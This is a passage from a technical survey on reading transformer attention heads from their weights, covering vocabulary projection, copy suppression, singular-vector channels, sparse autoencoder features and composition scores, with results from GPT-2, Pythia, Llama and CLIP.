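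A comparison of two BERT models trained from different random starting weights gave better support. After projection into the vocabulary, the value and output matrices of a layer in one model tended to match those of the same layer in the other. Without projection, the matching looked random, as expected for two models that share a vocabulary but not a coordinate system. Dar and colleagues also read single columns of W_V as lists of tokens, which is less reliable because a change of R mixes the columns without changing the full table.

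The arbitrariness of R also explains a result that Katz and Belinkov (2023) obtained in *VISIT* with vectors from a running model. They took 100 factual prompts that GPT-2 medium answers correctly, such as "The capital of Norway is", and recorded each head's averaged value vector at the last position. They translated this vector into tokens in two ways. In the first, they put its 64 numbers in the head's own slot of a full-width vector, with zeros elsewhere, and applied the unembedding. In the second, they multiplied by W_O before applying the unembedding. For each version, they compared the 50 highest-scoring tokens with those of the attention layer's output, the whole layer's output and the model's final output.

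The first version showed no relation to any of the three. After W_O, the overlap was clear and grew with depth, except for a drop in the last layers. Katz and Belinkov conclude that the numbers between W_V and W_O are coefficients for the rows of W_O and have no meaning in the vocabulary by themselves. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) addresses the same difficulty by trying to design attention so that the values are readable from the start.

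By 2026, projecting vectors into the vocabulary was a standard technique. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) lists it for residual streams, head outputs and single neurons, on the premise that the unembedding can decode all of them. Other papers decode parts of a head separately. *Tracing Facts or just Copies* (2025) decodes the singular vectors of the OV matrix, and *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) looks for the tokens whose unembedding vectors lie most nearly inside a head's subspace. The full table has the advantage of linking each input token to its outputs.

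### Passing tokens through the first MLP

The table assumes that a head receives token embeddings. In a model with MLPs, this stops being true after the first layer. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) subtracted the original embedding from GPT-2 small's residual stream just after the first MLP had added its output. The model's average loss over 3,000 documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044, so later layers did no worse without the embedding.

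They therefore replaced W_E in the table with the first MLP's output for each token, which they call the effective embedding:

MLP_0(W_E) M W_U

The MLP isn't linear, but this causes no difficulty, because one runs it once per token and uses the results as fixed rows.

*Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) uses the same substitution to identify heads that map "Monday" to "Tuesday" and "one" to "two". It tests eight kinds of sequence, including numbers, days, months and letters. A head counts as a successor head if, for more than half of the tokens, attending to the token raises its successor's score more than that of any other member of the same sequence. Such heads appear in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. The test is lenient in one respect, since it compares "Tuesday" only with the other days, not with the whole vocabulary.

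Researchers disagree on the exact fix. *Improving Transformers with Dynamically Composable Multi-Head Attention* (2024) adds the MLP's output to the embedding instead of replacing it, and reports better results than the embedding alone. With this sum, one head in the paper maps objects to their categories, and another tends to copy.

### A head that suppresses copies

Head 10.7 of GPT-2 small is one of the negative name movers from the IOI task. McDougall and colleagues studied what it does on ordinary text. If the head suppresses whatever it attends to, each token's own entry should be among the lowest in its row of the table. That entry was among the ten lowest for 84.70% of the vocabulary. Many of the exceptions were function words, such as "of" and "the".

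They checked this prediction on text from OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. Wherever the head gave a source token more than 10% of its attention, they computed the effect of the information it moved from that token. In 78.24% of these cases, the source token was again among the ten that the head lowered most. Sometimes the head lowered a closely related token most, such as "prison" when it attended to "prisons".

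The QK matrix explains which token the head attends to. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which raises the probability of "war".

To estimate how much of the head's behavior this account covers, McDougall and colleagues kept output only from the 5% of source tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. From each of these, they kept only the part that lowers that token's own score. The reduced head preserved 76.9% of the original's effect on the model's probabilities. When they kept this part of the output for all source tokens, the figure was 81.1%.

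These percentages depend on the measure. When the researchers compared the absolute change in loss instead, the reduced head preserved only 45%. The same kind of reduction preserved more than half the effect of many other late heads, though none scored as high as head 10.7. Copy suppression is probably the head's main function, but the 76.9% figure doesn't measure how specific that account is to this head.

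*Forbidden Facts* (2023) also found suppressive tables in Llama-2, in a task where the prompt forbids a certain word. Its suppression score compares how much a token lowers itself with how much it lowers other tokens. The most important heads for the task had suppressive tables. However, head 19.13, which was not part of the circuit, suppressed more strongly and attended more than head 31.27. A strongly suppressive table is therefore not enough to show that a head matters for the task.

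### Scoring heads for known relations

Until 2024, most researchers used token tables to confirm what they already suspected about a particular head. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, used them to search whole models with a method called MAPS. The method starts with a relation, such as country to capital, and a set of single-token pairs that express it, such as (France, Paris). A head's score is the share of pairs for which the second token is among the k highest entries in the first token's row. For most relations k was 10, or 25 for Llama-3.1, which has a larger vocabulary. Copying had a stricter k of 1 or 3. A head that scores 15% or more counts as implementing the relation, and searching the negated table finds heads that suppress it.

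Elhelo and Geva applied MAPS to 20 relations in six models, from GPT-2 xl to Llama-3.1 70B. To check whether their low threshold let in false positives, they also scored random matrices with the same mean and spread as the trained weights. For GPT-2 xl, five random matrices passed the threshold, compared with 250 heads in the trained model. None passed for the other five models.

They then compared the scores with the heads' outputs on prompts such as "This is a document about England". In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.95 for copying names and 0.85 for capitals, but only 0.45 for linking a job to its workplace. For mapping a word to its last letter, it was 0.67 when the head could attend only to the word itself and 0.36 when it attended normally. The table describes what the head does when it attends only to the word itself, and context can change that.

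For a causal test, they set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero at the last position of a prompt that required the relation. They compared this with removing the same number of random heads, and with the effect on tasks that use other relations. The accuracies for Pythia 12B, an open research model, include these:

| Relation | All heads | Its heads removed | Random heads removed | Other tasks, before and after removing its heads |
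|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% | 89%, then 90% |
| Year to following year | 92% | 0% | 87% | 83%, then 79% |
| Adjective to comparative | 91% | 20% | 82% | 92%, then 63% |
| Name copying | 100% | 24% | 100% | 90%, then 92% |
| Copying | 100% | 68% | 100% | 95%, then 88% |

The result for capitals is strong evidence that the table identifies heads the task needs. It doesn't show that only a few heads store the capitals, since the procedure could remove up to 150 heads. The comparison with random heads makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because those heads came from anywhere in the model, whereas high-scoring heads are mostly in the middle and upper layers. The other tasks are a better control, and performance on them usually fell only slightly, with comparatives as the main exception. In the Llama-3.1 models, the drops for the targeted relations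 were often smaller, but they were still larger than in both controls for 9 of 11 relations.

MAPS recovered the name movers and negative name movers of GPT-2 small. It also found 25 other heads in the model whose tables suggest similar functions, but which the earlier study of IOI had not identified. These heads may act in other tasks, or may seldom attend to names at all. In Llama-3.1, heads that share a value matrix often implemented the same relations, which is plausible because they read the same directions.

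### Where the table stops working

Early layers are hard to read because their output may not yet correspond to tokens in the vocabulary. Elhelo and Geva used GPT-4o to look for patterns in the strongest entries of 2,224 heads. It found a pattern in 60% to 96% of heads per layer in the middle and upper layers, and in 20% to 60% in the early and last layers. In a human check, GPT-4o was right about whether a pattern existed 80% of the time.

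By layer 10, earlier heads and MLPs have added much to the residual stream at each token, so the effective embedding captures only part of a head's input. McDougall and colleagues measured this for the keys of head 10.7. When they kept only the part of the key input along the effective embedding, attention to the relevant tokens fell by a median of 0.09, from an average of 0.21. The median fall was 0.06 when they instead used vectors from running the model up to that layer with each token able to attend only to itself and the start of the text. Those vectors could also serve as the rows of the table, though they contain nothing from the surrounding sentence. Including the first MLP in the embedding doesn't always help, since Elhelo and Geva got better results without it for Llama-3.1 70B.

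Missing context matters less for some functions. For names that span several tokens, the scores from single-token pairs predicted head outputs about as well as before in 53 of 64 combinations of model and relation. But the S-inhibition heads in IOI carry mostly the position of an earlier name, and no row or column of the table represents a position. Elhelo and Geva list positional features and idioms among the operations their method is likely to miss.

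*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) warns that a head can decode as copying even if the decoded direction doesn't cause the model's behaviour. It reports a copying score of 0.674 for one head that writes the repeated name in IOI-style sentences, but treats such scores as descriptive. To test causation, it replaces the value vector at the name's first mention, leaves the second mention unchanged, and checks whether the heads' output follows the substituted name.

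## Singular vectors and learned features as units of a head

The token table of a GPT-2 head has about 50,000 rows, but the head has at most 64 independent directions. If each direction had its own meaning, 64 labels would describe the head. Singular vectors are the obvious candidates for these directions because they can be computed from the weights alone. Sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of features from a model's recorded activations, provide other candidates. Either set may not match the units that the model uses.

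### Labelling read and write directions

Each term σ_k (x · r_k) w_k in the singular value decomposition of M acts as a separate channel of the head. Because the read directions r_k are perpendicular, an input along r_1 produces no output in channel 2.

To label a channel, a researcher multiplies w_k by the unembedding W_U and lists the tokens with the highest scores. The dot products of r_k with the token embeddings give a second list, which shows the tokens that drive the channel. In the cat-and-dog example, the first channel reads the first coordinate, which only "cat" has, and writes to the second, which the unembedding uses to score "cat". Both lists therefore have "cat" at the top.

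Reversing the signs of r_k and w_k together leaves the channel unchanged, so the bottom of each list matters as much as the top. In GPT-2 medium, the list for one direction of head 3 in layer 22 has fire at one end and ice at the other. Head 10 in the same layer has separate write directions for writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. The list for its strongest direction contains only very common words, which is typical.

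After a prompt whose expected next word is "fire", subtracting the fire direction from head 3 lowers the probability of that word much more than subtracting other directions does. The subtraction rarely changes the model's answer, because many other components also contribute to that answer.

Molina decoded both sides of each channel in layers 0, 5 and 11 of the smallest GPT-2 model. No head in layer 0 gave readable pairs. One head in layer 5 did, with terms from politics and chemistry, and so did nine of the 12 heads in layer 11. One of these nine deals with jobs and industries, and maps "Dairy" to "USDA" (the US Department of Agriculture) and "trading" to "Sales". Others deal with places, names, gendered words or punctuation. This is one author's reading of the lists, but it fits the token tables, where early layers were also hard to read.

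Readable lists are only weak evidence that a head works in these units. Chance doesn't explain them, since decoding random matrices gives no topics. But latent semantic analysis, an older search technique, applies the same decomposition to a table of how often each word occurs in each document, and the resulting directions often have clear topics too, even though the table performs no computation.

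Decoding only the write directions also hides what the head does with its topic. Multiplying M by −1 turns a head that copies names into one that suppresses them, but the write directions stay the same up to sign, so both heads would be labeled "names". Telling them apart requires decoding the read directions as well and keeping track of the signs.

*Tracing Facts or just Copies* decodes the singular vectors of heads that help a model resist a false statement. For example, a prompt might state that the official language of Australia is Indonesian and then ask for that language. The heads include 10.7 and 11.10 in GPT-2, the negative name movers from the IOI task. The decoded tokens couldn't show whether these heads suppress only false answers or any answer that the prompt contains. But when the prompt stated the correct answer, the heads suppressed that too, so they suppress copying in general.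 Their effect also varied with the subject, more so in a larger model, Pythia-6.9B.

The two sides are easy to mix up. For example, the paper writes the product as W_O W_V, the order for column vectors, but then decodes the rows of V, which are write directions only in the order for row vectors.

### Naming directions in an image model

The nearest token is a poor label for a direction that combines several ideas, so *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) describes each direction as a weighted mixture of concepts. The paper studies CLIP, a model that maps images and captions into a shared space, which lets researchers label directions in its image encoder with text.

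They decompose the OV matrices in the last four of the encoder's 24 layers. Each layer has 16 heads with 64 channels each, for a total of 4,096 channels across the four layers. Their algorithm, which needs no images, maps a write direction into the shared space and then picks concepts one at a time from a large public dictionary. It chooses each concept for its resemblance to both the part of the direction not yet explained and the concepts already chosen. After each choice, it refits all the weights, none of which may be negative.

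The strongest direction of one head is described by the phrases "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". Another head's strongest direction is described by "two girls", "doublepack", "two combatants" and "comedy duos", which suggests pairs of things. A list of the nearest concepts might not have shown what these phrases have in common.

To check the labels, Gentile and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5-mini, rate how well the concepts for each direction fit together, on a scale from 1 to 5, and measured how closely the weighted concepts matched the original direction. Taking the nearest concepts gave coherent lists but poor matches, while a standard algorithm that optimises only the match gave less coherent lists. Their own algorithm fell between the two. The coherence ratings show little about the head, though, because this algorithm chooses concepts for their similarity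 to each other.

A better test replaced the write directions in the last layer with versions rebuilt from the concepts. The model's image classification accuracy hardly changed on four datasets, so the concepts keep most of what these tasks need from the layer. However, even 50 concepts per direction didn't rebuild every direction fully.

The researchers also searched about 12 million images for those that best matched each direction. They used a model to judge how well these images agreed with the labels, and the agreement was good, especially in the last layer. Because the labels came from weights alone, this agreement is fairly independent evidence for them.

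They then used the labels to edit the model. The Waterbirds dataset shows birds against backgrounds that don't match their habitat, so a model that relies on the background makes mistakes. A language model picked out the directions whose labels concerned backgrounds, and the researchers set the strengths of those directions to zero. TextSpan, an earlier method, labels and removes whole heads, using their outputs on images to choose the labels.

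| Version of CLIP | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Same number of random directions removed | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole heads removed, using TextSpan | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Background directions removed | 82.7% | 70.6% |

The comparison with random directions shows that the labels identify directions that matter for this problem. But removing whole heads works almost as well, so most of the gain doesn't require splitting heads into channels.

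Other edits had smaller effects. Rescaling directions by their relevance to a task raised accuracy by 1.0 percentage point on flowers, 0.3 on aircraft and 0.8 on textures. Another edit suppressed directions linked to nudity and violence to try to make the model retrieve safe content even for unsafe queries. The share of searches with the right safe result in the top ten rose only from 29.3% to 29.5% for unsafe captions, and from 38.9% to 40.4% for unsafe images. A model trained for this purpose reached 46.3% for captions and 62.3% for images.

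CLIP is a favourable case because its last layers write almost directly into a space shared with text. The study shows that many write directions there have usable labels, but it doesn't explain why a decomposition defined by lengths and right angles should find meaningful directions.

### Why singular vectors might match features

In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) address this question for the QK matrix, which sets the attention scores. They define a feature as a direction that has a consistent meaning and some function in the model. Nobody knows these directions in advance in a real model, so they built a toy model in which they can observe the features.

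The toy model represents each token as a sum of features, each present at random with varying strength. It learns the feature directions and must recover the strengths from the sum, which is harder when features overlap. It also has one attention head, which is trained to attend when the query token contains one particular feature and the key token contains another. Training adjusts the feature directions and the head's weights together.

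Without an attention head, 20 features in a 10-dimensional space form ten pairs of opposite directions. When a head is trained to respond to one pair of features, its QK matrix has a single large singular value. The corresponding query-side singular vector points along the query feature, and the key-side vector points along the key feature. These two features also become perpendicular to all the others.

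In a run with 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs for the head to detect, all 40 features in those pairs lined up with singular vectors. Pairs that the head was supposed to respond to more strongly had larger singular values. In a smaller run with four pairs, the singular vectors tended to move first and the features followed, starting with the most important pair.

The result held in most but not all settings. In runs with four pairs, alignment was close to perfect when each feature was present in at least about 7% of tokens. At 3.8% only two pairs aligned, and at 2% only one. When the head had fewer dimensions than pairs to detect, the least important pairs shared the weakest singular vector, and the head could no longer distinguish them. Most of the other singular vectors still matched one feature each.

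#### What the theorems require

The intuition is that a head which should respond to one feature and ignore the rest will read along that feature, as long as the rest are spread evenly around it. In the theorems, p is the query feature and q the key feature that the head should detect. S is the sum of the matrices fᵀf over all query features f, and T is the same sum over key features. After ideal training, the attention score between positions i and j is

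score = α (x_i · p S⁻¹)(x_j · q T⁻¹)

where α sets the overall scale. The singular vectors therefore point along p S⁻¹ and q T⁻¹, which are corrected versions of the features. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, S and T are multiples of the identity matrix and the correction changes only lengths. The alignment is then exact.

Uneven features can make the correction large. Suppose the only query features are p = (1, 0) and f = (0.6, 0.8). Then p S⁻¹ points along (0.8, −0.6), which is 37 degrees away from p and perpendicular to f, so the head can detect p without responding to f.

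Another theorem allows for slightly uneven features. If S and T each deviate from a multiple of the identity by at most 5%, the singular vectors lie within about 15 degrees of the features. At 10% the guarantee weakens to about 52 degrees, and at 20% it is too loose to be useful. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the angle, so the vectors may well align better.

Much of the result also comes from how the theorems define the target. The ideal head that training imitates already uses p S⁻¹ and q T⁻¹, and the proof shows that training recovers it. This target is reasonable because it is the least-squares solution for a head that should respond to one pair and no other, but the theorems don't derive it from the task of predicting text.

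These results cover one pair of features. A separate theorem covers two pairs, with the head's weights fixed and the first pair already aligned. It shows that a penalty on overlap makes the second key feature perpendicular to the first, provided this doesn't make attention less accurate. No theorem covers several pairs that the model learns together with the head's weights, so the result for 20 pairs comes from simulation.

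#### A test in language models

If singular vectors match features, a head that attends to a token because of a few features should get most of its attention score from a few pairs of singular vectors. Franco and colleagues tested this in Pythia-160M and GPT-2 on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. From each score, they subtracted the average score of the other tokens, since only differences between scores affect attention, and then split the result into one term per pair of singular vectors.

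In 12 Pythia heads, measured on a single IOI sentence at different points in training, the scores started out spread over many channels and became concentrated in a few, typically one to four by the end. Randomly rotating the singular vectors while keeping the singular values removed this concentration, so it depends on these particular directions and doesn't follow from the low rank of the matrix. GPT-2 heads also usually needed few channels, though the number varied by head.

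The count of one to four probably understates how many channels matter. It is the smallest number of terms whose sum reaches the full score, and terms can be negative. If the terms are 10, −9 and 1, the score is 2, so the count is one because the first term alone exceeds the score, although the second is nearly as large. Pythia's heads have large terms of both signs. The comparison with rotated vectors avoids this problem because its main measure uses the size of every term.

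Alignment causes concentration, but other things could cause it too. Franco and colleagues mention that some singular vectors may line up with directions that are over-represented among all features. They also didn't identify individual features in the real models.

### Whether the argument carries over to values

Franco and colleagues' result applies only to QK matrices. They cite studies that found meaningful directions in OV matrices, but the toy model has no value vectors, so support for a similar result about OV matrices must come from other work or from adapting the argument.

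For a single feature, adapting it is straightforward. Suppose a head should write a vector z in proportion to the strength of feature q at the source, and ignore every other feature. If the strengths are independent, average zero and vary equally, fitting M by least squares gives

x M = (x · q T⁻¹) z

This has one channel. Its write direction is z, and its read direction is the same corrected version of q as before. As in the QK case, the read direction matches the feature if features are spread evenly.

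With several features, the outputs matter too. Suppose the features are again (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the head maps the first to (1, 0) and the second to (0, 1). It keeps the two features apart perfectly and writes both at equal strength. But its singular values are 1.58 and 0.79, and its channels look like this:

| Strength | Read direction | Write direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.58 | (0.45, −0.89) | (0.71, −0.71) |
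| 0.79 | (0.89, 0.45) | (0.71, 0.71) |

The stronger channel carries the difference between the two features, and the weaker one carries their sum. If the features stood for "cat" and "dog", a researcher decoding the stronger channel would find "cat" at one end and "dog" at the other, and might conclude that the head contrasts them. Singular vectors are perpendicular by definition, so they can't match features that overlap. Training made the important features perpendicular in the toy model, but in a language model many heads and MLPs use different features from the same residual stream, and it is unclear which of these can be perpendicular.

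Scores and values also differ in how they combine across heads. Each head applies its own softmax to its scores, so one head can't directly correct another's scores, but the heads' outputs are added together. If two heads always attend to the same tokens with the same weights, only the sum of their OV matrices affects the model, so training puts no direct pressure on either head to have a clean set of features. The case for alignment is therefore weaker for OV than for QK, except perhaps for heads whose attention patterns no other head shares.

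### Unstable vectors and unused strength

Even when features are perpendicular, singular vectors identify them only if the features differ in strength. In the cat-and-dog head, both singular values equal 1. Suppose small changes in the weights turn the first two rows of M from (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) into (0, 1, 0.001) and (0, 0.001, 1). The head does almost exactly what it did before, but its write directions are now (0, 0.71, 0.71) and (0, 0.71, −0.71). The first represents "cat" and "dog" together, and the second represents the contrast between them. Small weight changes can therefore rotate the individual directions a lot, while the plane containing them stays stable.

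How often this happens depends on the gaps between singular values. In one head of GPT-2 medium, the first 64 singular values decline roughly exponentially, to about 0.6. They look nearly equal on a logarithmic plot of all 1,024 values, but only because the drop to zero after them is so much larger. Exact ties are therefore not the main problem, but the gaps can still be small. If the 64 values fell from 10 to 0.6 by the same ratio at each step, each would be only about 4% below the one before. A researcher can test a label by checking whether it still applies after small random changes to the weights.

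A large singular value also doesn't mean that the model uses the channel much, because the channel's output depends on how far typical inputs extend along its read direction. A channel of strength 10 whose inputs are around 0.01 writes about 0.1, while a channel of strength 0.5 whose inputs are around 4 writes about 2. Before the attention weight is applied, the average squared size of a channel's output is σ_k² times the average of (x · r_k)². In Pythia's QK matrices, the largest contributions to attention often came from channels with some of the smallest singular values. Looking only at the strongest few directions could therefore miss most of what a head does on real text. Ahmad and colleagues learn a mask that selects the singular directions a task needs, rather than ranking them by strength.

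### Passing learned features through a head

A sparse autoencoder starts from the data instead of the weights. It is a small network that learns to rebuild recorded residual-stream vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ Σ_f s_f d_f

Here d_f is the direction of feature f and s_f is its strength at that position, which is zero for most features. The dictionary can contain many more features than the residual stream has dimensions, and their directions don't have to be perpendicular. In the two-feature example above, a dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) would describe the head correctly, unlike the singular vectors.

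Since the OV matrix M is linear, the head's contribution for feature f is s_f d_f M, multiplied by the attention weight. One can decode this output into tokens or compare it with the input direction of a feature in a later layer. If the autoencoder was trained on the raw residual stream, the contribution must also be divided by the recorded normalisation scale.

A head responds at least slightly to almost every direction, so finding that a feature passes through a head is not surprising in itself. In GPT-2 small, an average of one twelfth (64/768) of a random direction's squared length, or about 29% of its length, lies in the subspace that a head can read. For the finding to be informative, the feature has to produce a larger or more specific output than random directions do. The thousands of features in a dictionary also share the head's 64 value coordinates, so many of their outputs must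 overlap.

Learned dictionaries also have problems. Gentile and colleagues cite evidence that autoencoders trained on similar data can learn entirely different dictionaries, and that a more specific feature sometimes replaces a general one. Franco and colleagues object that autoencoders take a lot of compute to train and do not use the model's weights, so their features may describe distinctions that no head uses. A dictionary also never reconstructs the input perfectly, and the reconstruction error passes through the OV matrix too. A fair account of a head has to report how much of its output comes from that error.

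Singular vectors take little compute to find, and together they account for everything a head can carry. Learned features can describe overlapping meanings, but they depend on how the autoencoder was trained. Comparing the two is a sensible check. If a feature from the dictionary lies close to a read direction, and its output lies close to the matching write direction, two quite different methods give the same unit. If the feature spreads over many channels, the label of any one channel will be misleading for that feature.

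### Features that several heads carry

Learned features have another advantage when several heads carry the same feature. Suppose heads A and B each have one channel of strength 1 and write in the same direction. A reads along (0.8, 0.6) and B along (0.8, −0.6). If both give a token the same attention weight a, their combined output is

a × (1.6 × first coordinate) × the shared write direction

Passing (1, 0) through the heads gives 0.8 from A and 0.8 from B, and passing (0, 1) gives 0.6 and −0.6. When the contributions are added, the second coordinate cancels, so together the heads carry one feature, (1, 0). Neither head's singular vectors match this feature, since both read directions are 37 degrees away from it.

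The cancellation depends on attention. If A gives the token a weight of 0.9 and B a weight of 0.3, the combined read direction is (0.96, 0.36), and some of the second coordinate gets through. For several heads, the contribution of feature f at position j to position i is therefore

Σ_h a_ij(h) s_f d_f M(h)

with the sum running over the heads h of a layer. A researcher needs the attention weights from actual text to calculate it, so the weights alone can't show which features heads share.

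Real models show signs of such sharing. Franco and colleagues point to earlier work that found nearly identical singular vectors in several heads, and to a toy model in which several heads jointly compute one output. Molina passed common nouns through the last layer of GPT-2 and found that most individual heads mapped a noun to seemingly arbitrary tokens, but the sum of all the heads preserved its meaning. The heads that preserved the meaning individually mostly didn't produce the largest outputs, so they don't explain why the sum did.

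In that experiment, Molina added each output to the noun's original embedding before decoding it, so some of the preserved meaning may have come from the embedding. Decoding the summed output without the embedding, and comparing it with sums that leave out one head, would show whether several heads contribute to preserving the meaning.

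## Comparing what one head writes with what another reads

An attention head can write information to the residual stream at one position, and a head in a later layer can attend to that position and carry part of that information in its value vector. Elhage and colleagues call this value composition.

### Two heads in series

Suppose the attention weights are fixed. The earlier head adds A_1 X M_1 to the residual stream, and the later head multiplies this by its own attention weights and OV matrix:

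A_2 (A_1 X M_1) M_2 = (A_2 A_1) X (M_1 M_2)

The result has the same form as the output of a single head, with attention weights A_2 A_1 and combined map M_1 M_2, so Elhage and colleagues call the pair a virtual attention head. For example, two heads that each attend to the previous token form a virtual head that attends two tokens back. GPT-2 small has 144 heads but 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers.

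If two heads both have the running example's OV matrix, which maps (a,b,c) to (0,a,b), their combined map sends (a,b,c) to (0,0,a). The earlier head also writes b, but in the third coordinate, which the later head doesn't read. If the earlier head gives position 1 a weight of 0.7 and the later head gives the position in between a weight of 0.5, this route carries 0.35 × (0,0,a).

An earlier head can also affect a later head's queries or keys. These effects, called query composition and key composition, change the later head's attention pattern A_2, so no product of OV matrices describes them.

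### The composition score

To find pairs of heads that might work in series, Elhage and colleagues calculate a composition score from the weights:

score = ‖M_1 M_2‖ / (‖M_1‖ ‖M_2‖)

Here ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm. The score lies between 0 and 1, and the two identical heads above score 1/(√2 × √2) = 0.5. For query or key composition, the later head's QK matrix or its transpose replaces M_2.

Singular vectors show what the score measures. Let the earlier head have strengths σ_k and write directions w_k, and the later head strengths τ_l and read directions r_l. Then

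score² = Σ_k Σ_l σ_k² τ_l² (w_k · r_l)² / (Σ_k σ_k² × Σ_l τ_l²)

The square of the composition score is a weighted average of squared cosines between the directions one head writes and those the other reads. In 768 dimensions, the squared cosine between two random directions averages 1/768, so unrelated heads score about 0.036, the square root of 1/768. Elhage and colleagues therefore subtract the average score of random matrices.

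The weights in this average favour strong channels. Suppose the earlier head has channels of strength 10 and 1, and the later head has a single channel that reads exactly what the weaker one writes. The score is about 0.10, but it would be 0.995 if the later head read what the stronger channel writes. Like singular values, the score doesn't account for how far typical inputs extend along each read direction, so it can undervalue a weak channel that the model uses a lot.

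The score also does not distinguish M_2 from −M_2, and it is difficult to compare across layers. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* reports that the norms of OV matrices in GPT-2 small grow with depth, and that value-composition scores tend to fall as the norms in the denominator rise.

### Why single components give a clearer signal

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) tested the score on heads of GPT-2 small already known to interact in the IOI task. They focused on the four inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) and one name mover (9.9). The known pairs did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

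They then split each head's matrix into its 64 singular components and scored each one separately. The score for the connection between component 8.6.2 (the third of head 8.6, since the numbering starts at zero) and head 9.9 was five standard deviations above the average for head 8.6's components. One component also dominated in each of the other inhibition heads.

This works because, in the formula, the squared score of the whole matrix is an average of its components' squared scores, weighted by their squared strengths, so one strong connection can be hidden by 63 weak ones. For example, suppose all components are equally strong, one has a squared score of 0.1, and the rest have squared scores at the random level of 1/768. The whole matrix scores 0.053, barely above the random level of 0.036, while the one component scores 0.32. A component's strength cancels out of its score, so weak components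 can stand out too.

Value composition showed the same pattern. Duplicate token head 3.0 marks repeated names, and inhibition head 7.9 passes this information on. Components 3.0.1 and 3.0.2 overlapped with component 7.9.6 far more than the other components of head 3.0 did. Their two directions also separated repeated tokens from the rest fairly well on long sequences of random tokens with some repeats, which supports interpreting them as a duplication signal.

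The method did not work for the connection from previous-token head 4.11 to the keys of induction head 5.5. No component stood out there, perhaps because the signal uses many directions at once. Merullo and colleagues also relied on knowing which heads to examine, although they could identify much of the IOI circuit from the weights by starting at 7.9.6 and looking for the highest-scoring components. In Pythia-160M, they found an inhibition head that again used mainly one component to reach a mover head, and an induction head that fed that component through value composition.

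### Testing the channels

A high score doesn't show what a component does, so Merullo and colleagues removed components by setting their singular values to zero. They then measured the inhibition score, which is the mover head's attention to the indirect object minus its attention to the first mention of the subject. Removing the highest-scoring component of one inhibition head generally lowered the inhibition score by 7% to 14%. Head 7.3 was an exception, as removing its component alone had little effect.

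A second test kept only one component in each inhibition head. The average inhibition score fell from 0.7 to 0.3 when that was the highest-scoring component, and to 0.04 when it was the component with the largest singular value. Singular value was therefore a poor way to identify the component that mattered for inhibition.

They then replaced an inhibition head's entire output with a multiple of one write direction. This bypasses the head's attention and values, so the replacement contains no information about the sentence. They used 200 IOI sentences, half with the subject first and half with the indirect object first. Scaling component 8.10.1 one way made the mover head avoid the first name, and scaling it the other way made the head avoid the second. Random heads and other components didn't have this effect. The component therefore carries a relative position, which fits what Wang and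 colleagues found by patching.

The experiment on the value-composition channel used vectors from the plane spanned by the write directions of 3.0.1 and 3.0.2. Adding these vectors to the residual stream at one of the names, just before the inhibition heads, changed which name the mover head avoided. This is good evidence that later heads respond to the duplicate signal, but it doesn't isolate the value route, because the added vector also enters the inhibition heads' keys and can change where they attend.

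Patching the inhibition channel between minimally different sentences removed 97.5% of the logit difference between the names, but the model switched to the other name in only 35% of cases. Both results can hold because removing nearly all of the average lead leaves the names about level, so many individual answers stay the same. In earlier work, a single vector optimised directly for the same task reached 111.5% and 45.1%, so the channel found from weights came fairly close.

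### Recalling an item from a list

The inhibition channel also affects a task with more than two candidates. In the Laundry List task, a prompt lists several objects to buy, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model must supply the missing one. Merullo and colleagues wrote 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20. GPT-2 small does worse as lists get longer, and it tends to choose the last object whether or not it is correct.

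Scaling a single component could direct the mover head only to the first or last object. The researchers therefore varied three components together, one from each of heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. They tried all 9,261 combinations of values from −100 to 100 in steps of 10, and recorded which object the mover head attended to most. Each object had its own region in the three-dimensional space of settings. These regions shrank as the list grew, and began to break up at around nine or ten objects.

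Setting the components to a region chosen for the position of the correct answer raised accuracy on three objects from 64% to 86%. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. The gains were smaller for longer lists, as expected if the objects compete for limited space.

The improvement shows that the mover head can use a better pointer when it receives one, and that some errors arise before that head. It doesn't show that the model could have found the correct position itself, because the experimenters supplied it. The capacity explanation is plausible for GPT-2 small but may not carry over to larger models. Pythia-6.9B stays accurate up to about ten objects, and Merullo and colleagues leave open whether larger models use a different mechanism.

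### Measuring the overlap of whole subspaces

The projection kernel compares the whole subspace one head can write to with the whole subspace another can read from, rather than comparing single components. It ignores the strengths of the channels. For value composition, these subspaces are the span of the rows of the earlier head's W_O and the span of the columns of the later head's W_V. Neither depends on the arbitrary choice of coordinates for the value vectors.

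The calculation uses principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to the pair already chosen, and so on until the subspaces run out of dimensions. The kernel is the sum of the squared cosines:

K = Σ_i cos² θ_i

To compute the kernel for two 64-dimensional subspaces, one chooses 64 perpendicular unit vectors in each and adds up the squares of all 64 × 64 dot products between the two sets. The result ranges from 0, when the subspaces are perpendicular, to 64, when they are identical. If coordinate axes span both subspaces, the kernel is the number of axes they share.

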